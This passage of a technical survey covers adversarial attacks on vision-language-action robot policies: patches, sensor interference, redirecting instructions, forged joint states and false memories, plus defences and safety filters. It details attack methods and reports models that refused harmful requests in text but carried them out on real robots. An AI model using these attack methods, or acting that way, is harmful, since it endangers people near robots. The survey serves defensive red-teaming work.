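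Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging on a real arm. Flat patches caused 41–51% of trials to fail without averaging and 50–57% with it. Tex3D's 3D-printed objects caused about 67% to fail. In simulation, changing the camera angle cut the flat patch's failure rate from 100% to 67%, while the rate for textured objects stayed above 80% because their pattern turns with the object.

Averaging helps only with changes that the attacker included. Pang and colleagues varied the patch's angle, brightness, contrast and noise, but their software pasted it on top of the arm. The sphere and Tex3D avoid this problem because the simulator treats them as objects in the scene.

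### Interfering with light and sensors

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) describes an attack that optimises the scene's lighting to disrupt the robot's task, so an attacker may not need to leave an object behind.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones, using signals such as lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound. They recorded how the signals affected real sensors, then reproduced the effects in simulation, where they could test many settings safely before trying the attacks on real robots. How much the attacks reduced a policy's performance depended on its design and the task.

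These attacks avoid printing errors, but the attacker needs suitable equipment and has to get the signal to the sensor. A microphone attack matters only if the robot uses speech or other sound as input. Tests with printed patches do not cover either kind of interference.

### The order of tests

Cheap tests should come first, because they show what the expensive ones need to measure.

1. **Controls in simulation.** Run the same scenes with no patch, a grey patch, random noise and a picture of a robot arm, all in the same position and at the same size.
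2. **A white-box attack in simulation.** The owner has the weights even if the attacker does not. If a transferred patch later does more damage than this attack, the white-box search was too weak.
3. **Transfer attacks in simulation.** Make patches on the public base policy, its ancestor and at least one policy from another family. Make several on each.
4. **Objects in a changing simulated scene.** Vary the camera, lighting and object positions, and let the arm block the view. Include a plain version of every patterned object.
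5. **A real robot.** Print the strongest patterns and their controls, and alternate between them so that a change in lighting affects both. Use soft objects and low speeds, because a successful attack may move the arm unpredictably.
6. **Sensor interference.** Test this if the attacker could plausibly bring the equipment close enough.

The number of real-robot trials limits how confidently a test can rule out an attack. If an attack never succeeds in 30 independent trials, its true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

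### When a failed transfer attack is no reassurance

A transfer attack may fail because the tester chose the wrong surrogate. Someone who had tested OpenVLA only with patches from PaliGemma would have found them no more harmful than noise and missed the stronger patches from Prismatic. The tester should also check that each patch works on its own surrogate. A patch that fails there is broken, so its failure on the owner's policy is not evidence that the policy is secure. On a real robot, the camera recordings should show that the pattern was in view at the important moments.

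Even a well-run transfer test only covers attackers without the weights, so its result no longer applies if the weights are stolen. The owner should also repeat the test whenever someone publishes a model more closely related to the policy than those tested, because any attacker can then use it as a surrogate.

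## Testing the instruction, joint-state and history inputs

The instruction normally stays the same for the whole rollout, while the camera image changes from one prediction to the next. In a 100-step rollout, a policy that executes five actions per prediction processes the instruction 20 times, and OpenVLA, which executes one, processes it 100 times. One altered word can therefore influence every movement, while a sticker has a direct effect only when it is in the camera's view.

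### Redirecting a robot with a few changed letters

In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested whether a slightly altered instruction could make a robot carry out a different task, such as putting the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. An attack succeeded only if the robot failed the original task and completed the attacker's, so dropping the bowl on the table did not count. The altered instruction had to read like the original command and could not name the attacker's target or tell the robot to ignore other text.

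The attacker in this study can query the policy in the same scene. A search program looks for small edits that make the policy act as if someone had openly asked for the attacker's task. The program tests the best candidates in full rollouts, then scores new candidates on the states those rollouts reached, which are the ones that matter in the tracking bound.

| Policy | Original task, no attack | Attacker's task, asked openly | Attack success | Characters edited |
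|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases on seven of the nine policies, editing about 3.4 characters on average. These rates cover only cases where the policy could complete both tasks when instructed directly. OpenVLA could do so in at most 69.4% of cases, so the attack redirected it in at most about 64% of all cases.

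Each success also comes from a single rollout, with a fixed random seed and the same starting state used in the search. The results show that a redirecting instruction usually exists for a given scene, but not that the same instruction would still work if somebody moved the bowl.

Ordinary typing errors are much less dangerous. On the Goal suite, a search that tried random edits under the same rules redirected π0.5 in 11.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full method. A search that scored candidates only on fixed observations reached 54.8%, so a tester who skips the rollouts will underestimate the attack.

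The reported figure of 41.6 policy queries per successful attack looks too low. Under the study's definition, it includes rollouts of the original task, the attacker's task and the final instruction. In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 105 steps for π0.5 on this suite. At five actions per query, three rollouts of that length would take about 63 queries. The lower figure therefore seems a poor basis for an owner's query limit.

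In π0.5, the attack's effect came from the altered destination word. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the network's internal values for that word with those from the original instruction, the first actions no longer resembled the attacker's task. Replacing the values for words such as "put" or "bowl" made little difference. Testers can therefore start with the words that name destinations.

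The attack also worked against three policies on a small real robot arm, but the search for altered instructions was run on the arm itself, which a visitor could hardly do unnoticed. An attacker with a copy of the policy could search in simulation instead, though the study did not test whether instructions found that way would work on the real arm.

### Correcting the instruction before the policy reads it

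Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways to clean up the text before it reaches π0.5, again on the Goal suite. The attacker knew which method was in use and searched for attacks that would work against it.

| Treatment of the instruction | Attack success | Normal success retained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95.1% | 100% |
| standardise Unicode characters | 92.4% | 99.7% |
| standardise spaces | 83.7% | 99.4% |
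| remove punctuation | 58.3% | 98.6% |
| correct spelling | 31.8% | 96.9% |
| replace with the nearest command on a fixed list | 7.4% | 94.2% |

The spelling corrector replaces an unknown word with the closest word in the task vocabulary if the two differ by at most one or two letters. The task list is stricter because the policy never receives the submitted text, so an attacker can succeed only by making the matching program choose the wrong command.

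A more persistent attacker might succeed more often than the table suggests. Removing punctuation leaves changed letters in place, so it should not reduce the success of an attacker who changes only letters. Attack success still fell to 58.3%, which suggests that the search missed some attacks that would have worked. The 31.8% for spelling correction could be too low for the same reason.

The task list removes much of the flexibility that a language interface provides. The robot can do only what is on the list, and the matching program may match other requests to the nearest entry. The program scores each entry by averaging two measures, one of shared words and one of shared spelling. "Move the mug next to the plate" scores about 0.6 out of 1 against "put the mug on the plate", so if no other entry scores higher, the robot puts the mug on the plate.

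The rule as described has no minimum score, so even a meaningless instruction produces a valid command. An owner could reject low scores and ask the user to confirm the chosen command, but this would interrupt users more often. The 94.2% figure does not measure this loss because it comes from benchmark instructions rather than from people asking for tasks outside the list.

Spelling correction can also alter legitimate requests. If the corrector's vocabulary contains "pen" but not "pan", it may change "pan" to "pen" and make the robot fetch the wrong object.

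### SABER and the side effects of altered instructions

A robot can complete its task and still waste time or hit things. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to edit instructions and rewarded it for one of three outcomes: task failure, longer action sequences or more constraint violations. The violations include collisions, excessive force, joint-limit breaches and abnormally large actions. This attacker model needs no gradients from the robot policy. After training against π0.5, it attacked six policies on tasks it had not seen.

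| LIBERO suite | Success without / with attack | Length of action sequence | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% / 86.7% | 1.95 times | 1.06 times |
| Object | 97.8% / 88.9% | 1.44 times | 0.99 times |
| Goal | 100% / 51.1% | 2.56 times | 2.59 times |
| Long | 82.2% / 66.7% | 1.15 times | 1.39 times |
| All | 93.9% / 73.3% | 1.55 times | 1.33 times |

Each column comes from a separately trained attacker. The tests used only 15 rollouts per policy and suite, all in simulation. Wu and colleagues report no control with random edits of the same length, so the table can't be used to tell how much of the effect comes from the attacker's choice of edits and how much from strange wording in general.

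The attacker could change up to 200 characters, compared with the 12 that Puthumanaillam and colleagues allowed. It changed an average of 13 characters to make tasks fail, 64 to cause violations and 122 to lengthen the movement. An instruction such as "Put the bowl on the stove" has only 25 characters, so the longer edits must add whole phrases, which a person checking the instruction would probably notice.

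The violation count is also hard to interpret. Without any attack, the policies averaged 618 violations in rollouts of about 184 steps, or more than three per step, so the count evidently includes much that happens in normal operation. Longer rollouts also leave more time for violations. Testers should count serious collisions separately and divide each count by the number of steps.

Success fell most on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. In other suites, the layout can reveal the task. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on the Object suite in which the instruction named a different object from usual. π0.5 and three other policies still went for the original object in 86.5–98.3% of trials.

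This is hard to reconcile with the redirection study, in which π0.5 completed the attacker's task on the Object suite in 96.8% of cases when openly told to do it. The two tests may have used different versions of the policy or different kinds of target. Before testing altered instructions, a tester should replace the original instruction with a plain one for another task and check that the robot does that task. If it does not, the policy may resist misspellings only because it ignores the text.

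### Moving without a valid instruction

Demonstrations contain no refusals and no examples of waiting for an instruction, and some developers even delete the moments when the robot stands still.

Jang and colleagues gave six policies an empty instruction in 200 simulated kitchen scenes each, and all six moved in every rollout. Five completed some task in 30.5–94.0% of rollouts, with π0.5 having the highest rate. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task but almost always went to the stove. Every policy also moved when given a vague request or a nonsense string.

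An attacker who can only delete or garble the instruction can therefore make the robot act rather than stop. The attacker cannot choose the task freely, but each policy favoured one or two tasks, which anyone with a copy of the weights could identify beforehand.

Policies also moved when the instruction was impossible. Jang and colleagues told two versions of GR00T to do things such as paint the cabinet red. Each version moved in all 200 of its rollouts. One completed an unrelated task in 61% of its rollouts, and the other did so in 73%.

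The simplest protection blocks movement when there is no instruction, but it lets nonsense through. Jang and colleagues tried three others:

- **A warning in the instruction.** They added a sentence telling the robot not to move if it had no task. It never kept any of the six policies still, and it cut SmolVLA's success on valid instructions from 75.5% to 1%.
- **A comparison with the empty instruction.** The program asks the policy for two action chunks, one with the given instruction and one with none. If they differ no more than random noise would explain, the robot stays still. This worked for five policies. With π0.5 it blocked 22% of valid instructions and let 34% of nonsense ones through.
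- **Training examples of standing still.** Fine-tuned versions of GR00T completed no task in 1,800 rollouts with empty, vague or nonsense instructions. In two of three training runs, however, the arm often drifted by 5 cm or more. All three versions still moved when the instruction named an absent object, and they completed some task in 66–70% of those rollouts.

None of these three methods checks whether the robot can carry out the request in the scene in front of it. A test set should therefore include impossible requests that look like normal commands, and testers should count any movement as well as completed tasks.

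### Refusing unsafe instructions

A clear and feasible instruction can still be dangerous. RoboHarm, a benchmark from *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), contains one openly harmful task, stabbing a doll, and four that sound ordinary but can be dangerous. It tests general multimodal models that control a robot through software tools. Two models that had refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text never refused in 201 trials on a real robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused two of 100 harmful instructions in RoboHarm and carried out 60.

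RoboHarm does not test cloned policies. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put both cloned policies and the kind of system RoboHarm tests in the same simulated household scenes, such as one with a cat in the path of a microwave door. A VLA policy cannot refuse in words, so they counted it as declining if the gripper stayed within 3 cm of its start and touched nothing. The eight VLA policies they tested almost never declined.

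The VLA policies nevertheless caused little harm, because they could rarely complete the tasks. When Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on harmless demonstrations, the policies completed more of the safe tasks and also caused more harm. A low harm rate is reassuring only if the policy can perform similar actions in a safe scene.

*ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) counts any predicted movement above a small threshold as unsafe, even if it is harmless. By this measure, ten of 13 policy families produced an unsafe action every time, and OpenVLA did so 95.67% of the time. Since the policies that Jang and colleagues tested moved even without an instruction, these figures show little about how policies respond to danger in particular.

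Robot training may remove some of the information that a refusal would need. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal values of the original language and vision-language models to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones almost perfectly. It did much worse with the values of the models after robot training, especially when the instruction only implied the harm. Separate safety filters caught mostly blunt requests, and the policies carried out the harmful requests that the filters missed.

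An attacker with access to the instruction may therefore not need to disguise it. If a robot has no effective outside check, testers should try a plain request for a harmful action before they try misspelled instructions.

### Text in the camera's view

Printed words can act as a command, or as a false label that makes the vision system mistake one object for another. Liu and colleagues point out that a filter for malicious text does not solve the problem of signs acting as commands, because even a polite sentence should not override the user's request.

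Research on mislabelled objects mostly concerns the vision models on which robot policies are built. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which examines such attacks in household manipulation, reports that a handwritten label can make the image model CLIP classify an object as whatever the label says. It cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. A robot policy built on a model with this weakness may inherit it, but classification errors do not show how often a robot arm would pick up the wrong object.

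Research on signs that act as commands mostly concerns robots that use a language model to plan their actions. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) discusses CHAI, an attack in which text in the scene changes the robot's actions, and studies text that slows the robot down by making the model reason for longer. A cloned policy has no separate reasoning step for reading and following signs, and its demonstrations normally contain no examples of this behaviour. The policy is therefore less likely to follow a sign, but there is too little direct evidence to rule it out.

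A tester can measure how a word on a label affects the policy by placing three labels of the same size in the same spot in turn: one with the name of another object in the scene, one with an unrelated word, and one blank. If only the object's name sends the robot to the wrong place, the policy is responding to the word. If the blank label causes just as many errors, the label is acting like an ordinary visual obstruction.

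### False joint readings

Almost no one has studied run-time attacks on the joint state of a cleanly trained VLA policy. Liu and colleagues discuss four studies in the category of robot state. Two of them, including State Backdoor, plant backdoors. Another attacks a robot controlled by a language model, and the fourth attacks a model that predicts future scenes.

Policies use joint-state input in different ways. According to *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026), π0.5 converts it to text tokens, OpenVLA-OFT feeds it into the language model as continuous values, and GR00T N1 sends it directly to the action head. The paper also cites evidence that a policy can rely so heavily on joint readings that it continues through the motions of a task after visibly failing. If a false reading indicated that the gripper had closed on a cup, such a policy might move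 the arm to the shelf without the cup.

A simple model shows how a tester could measure this reliance. Suppose an arm at position $x$ moves a tenth of the way to its target $g$ at each step. It judges its position partly from the joint state, with weight $w$, and partly from the camera. If an attacker shifts the joint reading by $b$, the movement becomes

$$0.1\,\big[w\,(g-x-b)+(1-w)(g-x)\big]=0.1\,(g-x-wb)$$

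The arm stops when this reaches zero, at $x=g-wb$. With a shift of 4 cm and $w=0.5$, the arm misses by 2 cm. A tester can estimate $w$ by adding a known shift, measuring the miss and dividing the miss by the shift. Real policies are not linear, and the estimate may change during a task, for instance when the gripper hides the object from the camera. The test should also include frozen and delayed readings and a false gripper state, with normal sensor error as a control.

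Checking the readings only against each other offers limited protection. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes how an attacker can forge consistent readings by generating one slightly disturbed movement and calculating all the positions, speeds and forces from it. Forged readings are harder to hide when they are compared with the camera image, unless the attacker also controls the image.

Some systems do not check incoming data against the robot's real surroundings. *RIPA* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for attacks that sent false data about the surroundings to robots controlled by a language model, even when the data contradicted what was really there. Those robots did not use policies trained by behavioural cloning, but the result shows why a tester should include physically impossible readings.

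### False memories

Only policies with memory have a stored history to attack, and direct evidence on such attacks is again scarce. Liu and colleagues list two studies under context and memory, but these target language-model planners and multimodal agents, not the stored observations of a VLA policy.

The closest evidence comes from an audit by Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. They used a simulated task in which a robot must return a block to the tray it came from. When both trays are empty, the current image does not show which tray is correct. They replaced the memory of two frozen policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, with the history of a rollout that had started at the other tray.

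Both policies then failed all 48 rollouts, and every time the robot headed for the tray in the false history. With the robot's own history rebuilt in the same way, Mem-0 succeeded in 47 of 48 rollouts and BridgeVLA++ in all 48, so the replacement procedure itself did not cause the failures. An attacker who could write to the memory could therefore choose the outcome without changing the weights, image or instruction.

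Memory had a much weaker influence on a real two-armed robot running retrained versions of Mem-0. In 16 comparisons on the tray task, the arm's direction followed the swapped history three times and did not change in nine. Changing the random seed altered the planned actions about nine times as much as swapping the history did. The robot was unreliable even with the correct memory, reaching the right tray in six of 32 attempts, so this result is weak evidence of how memory would affect a more capable robot.

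*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) describes more selective edits to the history of a policy that remembers past video frames. Hiding one completed pick-and-place movement from the history made the policy count one too few and repeat the movement. When locations, colours or demonstrations in the history were replaced, the policy acted on the replacements, although it had not been trained on edited histories. Someone might cause the same counting error by briefly covering the camera, without access to the memory, but the study did not test this.

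Protecting part of the memory can limit the damage from erasure. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, Mem-0 normally completed 26 of 36 rollouts of another task. Erasing its memory partway through reduced this to 6. Restoring one 4,096-byte part from a protected copy raised it to 20, as many as rebuilding the whole memory. The copy must be made before the tampering and stored where the attacker cannot change it. The test only covered erased memory, so it does not show whether restoring the same part would also correct a convincing false history.

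## Choosing defences against altered inputs

An owner whose policy fails these tests can retrain it, repair its camera images, compare those images with its joint readings, or limit the movements it can cause. Simple image filters give little protection. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, JPEG compression lowered the average failure rate under attack only from 81.0% to 79.2%, and blurring only to 80.2%.

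### Retraining the image encoder

*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* presents both the EDPA patch attack and a defence that trains on EDPA's patches. Besides the image encoder, the attack uses the encoder that turns the instruction into tokens. Let $p_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ image tokens without the patch, $p'_i$ the same token with it, and $w_j$ one of $M$ word tokens. The attacker maximises

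$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\frac{1-\alpha}{NM}\sum_{i,j}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p'_i,w_j)\big|$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between $p_i$ and $p'_j$, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The first term, including the setting $\tau$, is the one that Pang and colleagues also use to scramble image tokens. The second grows when the patch changes how well parts of the image match the words. If the similarity between an image token showing a bowl and the word "bowl" falls from 0.6 to 0.1, that pair contributes 0.5 to the sum.

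With patches covering 5% of the image, OpenVLA failed every LIBERO rollout. The average failure rate rose from 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 15% to 46% for π0. Random noise patches alone raised it to 14% for OpenVLA-OFT and 19% for π0.

The defence retrains only the image encoder. With $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $v$ for a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ for the same image with a patch, it minimises

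$$\tfrac12\lVert E(v)-E_0(v)\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves the encoder's output on clean images, and the second trains it to produce the clean output when a patch is present. Training keeps changing the patch and restarts it from noise every 1,000 steps, so the encoder is exposed to many patterns. The finished policy runs as fast as before.

After retraining, OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA fell from 100% to 66%, while failures on unaltered inputs rose by about 1.5 percentage points. Noise patches became almost harmless. But under UADA, which targets the actions directly, the retrained policy still failed 78% of rollouts, and 97% on the Long suite.

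Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that a defence should also control where the policy looks. Their method, SARF, again changes only the image encoder. A frozen copy of the original policy sees the clean image and acts as the teacher, and the loss has three parts:

- **Features.** The new encoder's tokens must point in the same direction as the teacher's.
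- **Attention.** The tokens that produce actions must spread their attention over the image as the teacher's do. If a patch draws 80% of the attention away from the bowl and gripper, this part of the loss becomes large.
- **Geometry.** Similarities between pairs of image tokens must match the teacher's, mainly in regions relevant to the instruction.

The attention term matters most. On the Spatial suite, the failure rate under attack was 17.0% with all three terms and 87.5% without the attention term. Removing the feature term instead raised the failure rate on clean inputs from 14.4% to 31.6%.

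Zhang and colleagues tested SARF with their own attack, AGSD, which pulls attention towards the patch and disrupts the image features. The attack was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the defence, because they recomputed the patch against the retrained policy. After retraining with SARF, OpenVLA failed 28.6% of rollouts on average under attack, compared with 100% before retraining and 23.5% on clean images. With EDPA's defence, the failure rate under AGSD was still 96.6%.

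The adaptive test is incomplete because AGSD mainly attacks the attention that SARF trains the policy to protect. An attacker could instead optimise the actions directly, and Zhang and colleagues do not report recomputing UADA against the retrained policy. Their comparison with EDPA's defence on older attacks is also weak. The average failure rates match the earlier paper's to the decimal, which suggests they copied the figures instead of repeating the tests with their own patch positions.

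A printed AGSD patch reduced a real arm's average success over three tasks from 72% to 23%. Success under attack was 65% with SARF and 41% with EDPA's defence. The test used the same patch against all three policies, so it was not adaptive.

### Repairing the image or the internal signals

An owner who cannot retrain the policy can try to remove the patch from each image. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use the policy's own attention to find it. Every 20 control steps, their method does the following:

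1. It looks for image regions that hold the policy's attention over time, and gives less weight to those where the joint state places the arm and gripper.
2. It tries nine treatments on up to five regions, including grey fill, blur and filling the region in to match its surroundings.
3. It keeps a treatment only if attention to the region falls and a different kind of treatment leaves attention elsewhere about the same.
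4. It prefers treatments that reduce attention most and make the policy more certain of its next action.

The method normally keeps the chosen treatment until the next search and stores earlier ones in memory for reuse. With both features removed, success under attack was only 4%.

RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate under UADA from 0% to 52.9%. PAD, an older method that locates a patch by its visual irregularities and blacks it out, reached 40.8%. With three other kinds of patch, RECLAIM reached 38–55%. It raised the success rate of another policy, NORA, by only three points, from 37.1% to 40.1%.

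With RECLAIM, success on clean images fell by about one percentage point on average, but on the Long suite it fell from 10 to 6 of 20 rollouts. Sixty rollouts with a plain grey patch provide a better estimate for Long, where success fell from 53% to 28%. RECLAIM can therefore reduce success more than a harmless sticker does.

It also adds an uneven delay. Ordinary control steps took about as long as before, but each full search took almost six seconds, which raised the average time per step from 265 ms to 549 ms. A robot can pause that long when nothing on the table is moving, but not while someone is reaching across it.

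Zhu and colleagues used patches made in advance, without knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attacker could penalise attention on the patch during optimisation, so that the defence's search never selects it. The attacker could also place the patch beside the arm, where the defence discounts attention.

In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) change the policy's internal values rather than the image. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these values into separate features, and select the feature that most reliably switches on when a patch appears. The method subtracts part of that feature only when a simple classifier detects a patch.

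The gains were small. In 500 rollouts on the Long suite with a UADA patch visible for ten short periods, π0.5's success rate rose from 26.0% to 32.4%. With three such periods, it rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, which could be chance. SmolVLA gained 1.4 points at most and lost 4.8 points on clean images. When the patch stayed in view throughout, as a sticker normally would, π0.5's success rate fell from 12.4% to 9.0%.

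The method worked much better against an ordinary picture of a gripper, raising success from 4.4% to 33.6% with ten periods. For that test, Horiba and colleagues trained the classifier on the same picture. They did not test an adaptive attacker, who could try to design a patch that avoids activating the feature or the classifier.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change where the policy sees the robot's arm but not the arm's measured joint angles. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* builds a detector on this difference.

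VLA-Hijack is designed to weaken the robot arm's visual features, because every policy has to locate its own arm before it can plan a movement. UADA's loss depends only on actions, but its patches also disrupt the policy's perception of the arm by producing features like those of a second robot arm.

The detector uses the joint state, the robot's known shape and the camera's calibrated position to calculate which image tokens should show the gripper and wrist. It then compares every token with typical robot and background features from clean images. This gives each token $k$ a weight $\rho_k$ for how strongly it looks like the robot, with the weights adding up to 1. If $d_k$ is the token's distance from the expected robot region, the discrepancy is

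$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k\rho_k d_k^2}$$

Suppose 90% of the weight lies in the expected region and 10% on a patch ten tokens away. Then $D=\sqrt{0.1\times10^2}\approx3.2$, whereas a correctly perceived arm gives $D$ near zero.

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the method uses gradients to find the tokens responsible and hides them from the encoder's attention, one after another, until $D$ falls below the threshold or it reaches a limit. Under UADA, OpenVLA's average success rate rose from 0% to 64%, compared with 68% on clean images with or without the defence. Under VLA-Hijack, π0's rate rose from 21% to 89%. A real arm succeeded in 5 of 20 attacked trials without the defence and 16 of 20 with it.

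The detector flagged 97.8% of attacked images for OpenVLA and 93.8% for π0, with false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 0.9% on clean images. These false-alarm rates are acceptable when an alarm only hides a few tokens. If an alarm stopped the robot, a 1.7% rate would interrupt 82% of clean 100-image rollouts, assuming independent errors. Errors in successive images are probably correlated, which would lower this figure.

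Two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA support the explanation. Both added a penalty to UADA, one for changing the arm's features and the other for the discrepancy $D$ itself. With a weak penalty, the patch still worked but the detector caught it, while a strong penalty made the patch harder to detect but little more damaging than random noise. UADA evidently gets most of its effect by disrupting how the policy represents the arm, so an attacker who avoids doing this needs another way to change the actions.

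A patch may evade the detector by disrupting how the policy sees the object it is handling while leaving the arm's features intact. The defence explicitly leaves this gap, on the grounds that such attacks may need detailed knowledge of the task and transfer less well. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) weakens that argument by describing a transferable patch that disrupts whichever task object the attacker places it on. Chen and colleagues' Tex3D textures, which also sit on the object, transferred from π0 to π0.5. The detector was not tested against either attack, and both adaptive attacks in its tests started from UADA on a single suite.

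The method also depends on joint-state readings that an attacker has not altered and on an accurate camera position. Turning the camera by a few degrees can set off an alarm, which helps an owner notice that the camera has been knocked but causes false alarms until someone recalibrates it.

### Speed limits, stops and safety filters

A limit enforced outside the policy works regardless of what caused a bad command. The simplest is a cap on speed and force in the motor controller, which needs no camera. Since the energy of an impact grows with the square of speed, slowing an arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s reduces that energy to a sixteenth. However, the cap slows the arm's work even when nobody is near.

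A control barrier function makes the limit depend on the situation. Let $h$ be the distance to a person. The safety filter replaces the policy's command $u_{\text{policy}}$ with the closest command $u$ that meets a condition on how fast this distance shrinks:

$$\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\gamma h$$

With $\gamma=1$ per second, the arm's speed towards the person in m/s may not exceed its distance from them in metres. An arm 0.3 m away may approach at up to 0.3 m/s, and one 0.1 m away at up to 0.1 m/s. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the person and 0.2 m/s sideways when the arm is 0.3 m away, the filter reduces the first to 0.3 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. An arm that starts 0.3 m away and always approaches at the limit is 0.11 m away after one second and, in theory, never touches a person who stands still.

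*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) proves that such a filter prevents collisions with the gripper of a VLA-controlled robot, provided the system has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely in a modelled shape. A vision-language model names one obstacle, a detector finds it in the image, and depth measurements supply its shape. An error at any of these steps invalidates the guarantee.

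*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends this design to the wrist and forearm and tracks obstacles as they move. In simulation with π0.5, the filter reduced the share of rollouts with a collision from 65.6% to 27.3% and raised the share completed without one from 29.4% to 50.4%. A real arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 trials with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Calculating the safe command took at most 2.2 ms in 99% of cases.

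None of these trials included an attacker, and more than a quarter of the simulated rollouts still ended in contact. The filter also lets the policy's original command through when it finds no command that meets all the limits. That may be tolerable in an experiment, but an attacker could try to cause this situation, so a secured robot should stop instead.

Stopping the robot or filtering its commands can leave the task unfinished. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the closest safe command does not necessarily lead back to the task. If a patch keeps steering the arm towards a person, the filter may hold the arm at the safety boundary indefinitely, so the attacker still prevents the robot from doing its work.

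If a filter uses the same camera as the policy, one patch might mislead both. Liu and colleagues warn that a monitor relying on the same corrupted information may repeat the error it should catch. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by the policy's own attention, which seems a poor choice against patches that redirect that attention. A separate distance sensor or a light curtain would be harder to fool with a printed pattern.

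Even with perfect sensing, a filter of this kind cannot distinguish a wrong but gentle action from a right one. If a patch makes the robot slowly put cleaning fluid on the food shelf without touching anything else, the action stays within every speed, force and distance limit.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

| Defence | Test | Success under attack, without / with defence | Clean success, without / with defence | Added delay | Adaptive attack |
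|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA's retraining | OpenVLA, EDPA patch | 0% / 34% | 75% / 73% | none | none reported; 3% success under the later AGSD patch |
| SARF | OpenVLA, AGSD patch | 0% / 71% | 77% / 77% | none | included in the 71% |
| RECLAIM | OpenVLA, UADA patch | 0% / 53% | 69% / 68% | 284 ms per step on average | none reported |
| Detect and Suppress | π0.5, Long suite, UADA patch in ten short periods | 26% / 32% | 54% / 55% | not reported | none reported |
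| Joint-state check | OpenVLA, UADA patch | 0% / 64% | 68% / 68% | not reported | two, weakened to about the effect of noise |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan's safety filter | π0.5, moving obstacles | not tested | 1–7 points lower in four of six conditions | 2.2 ms, without sensing | none reported |

The success rates come from different patches and test conditions, so they do not rank the defences exactly.

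The best-supported defence against a visitor with a printed patch is to use SARF retraining, the joint-state check and physical limits together. Retraining changes the encoder's features, so the owner must recalibrate the check afterwards. None of these studies tests the combination, and multiplying the separate miss rates could underestimate the combined rate, because one unusual patch could defeat both the retraining and the check. RECLAIM is an option for slow, short tasks in still scenes when retraining is impossible. CertVLA offers a guarantee for patches up to a known size, but it requires many extra policy queries.

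If the attacker can mark the objects the robot handles, the joint-state check may miss the attack. The owner should include patterned objects in retraining and confirm important results by other means, such as a barcode reader that identifies the bottle in the gripper.

An intruder who controls the camera feed can change the whole image slightly, so there is no single region to remove. EDPA's defence and SARF don't address this because they train only on patches. The intruder may also be able to forge the joint state. Authentication and encryption are the first defences against such an intruder, backed by physical limits whose sensors and controller run on a separate system.

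Altered instructions require command normalisation because image defences do not correct them, while hidden triggers require the backdoor detectors. In both cases, physical limits can still reduce the force of a collision.

A customer who rents a policy over a network may have no access to its weights or internal values. Liu and colleagues note that retraining may be impossible with closed models. RECLAIM, Detect and Suppress, and the joint-state check also need internal access. That customer has to rely mainly on limits outside the policy, and should give the robot only tasks in which a mistake made with gentle movements would do little harm.

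## Certifying actions against patches of limited size

A defence that stops every patch in a test may still fail against patches that were not tested. A certificate is a proof that covers every patch up to a stated size, whatever its colours or design, including both coloured noise and the natural-looking patches of *Hidden in Plain Sight*. It holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

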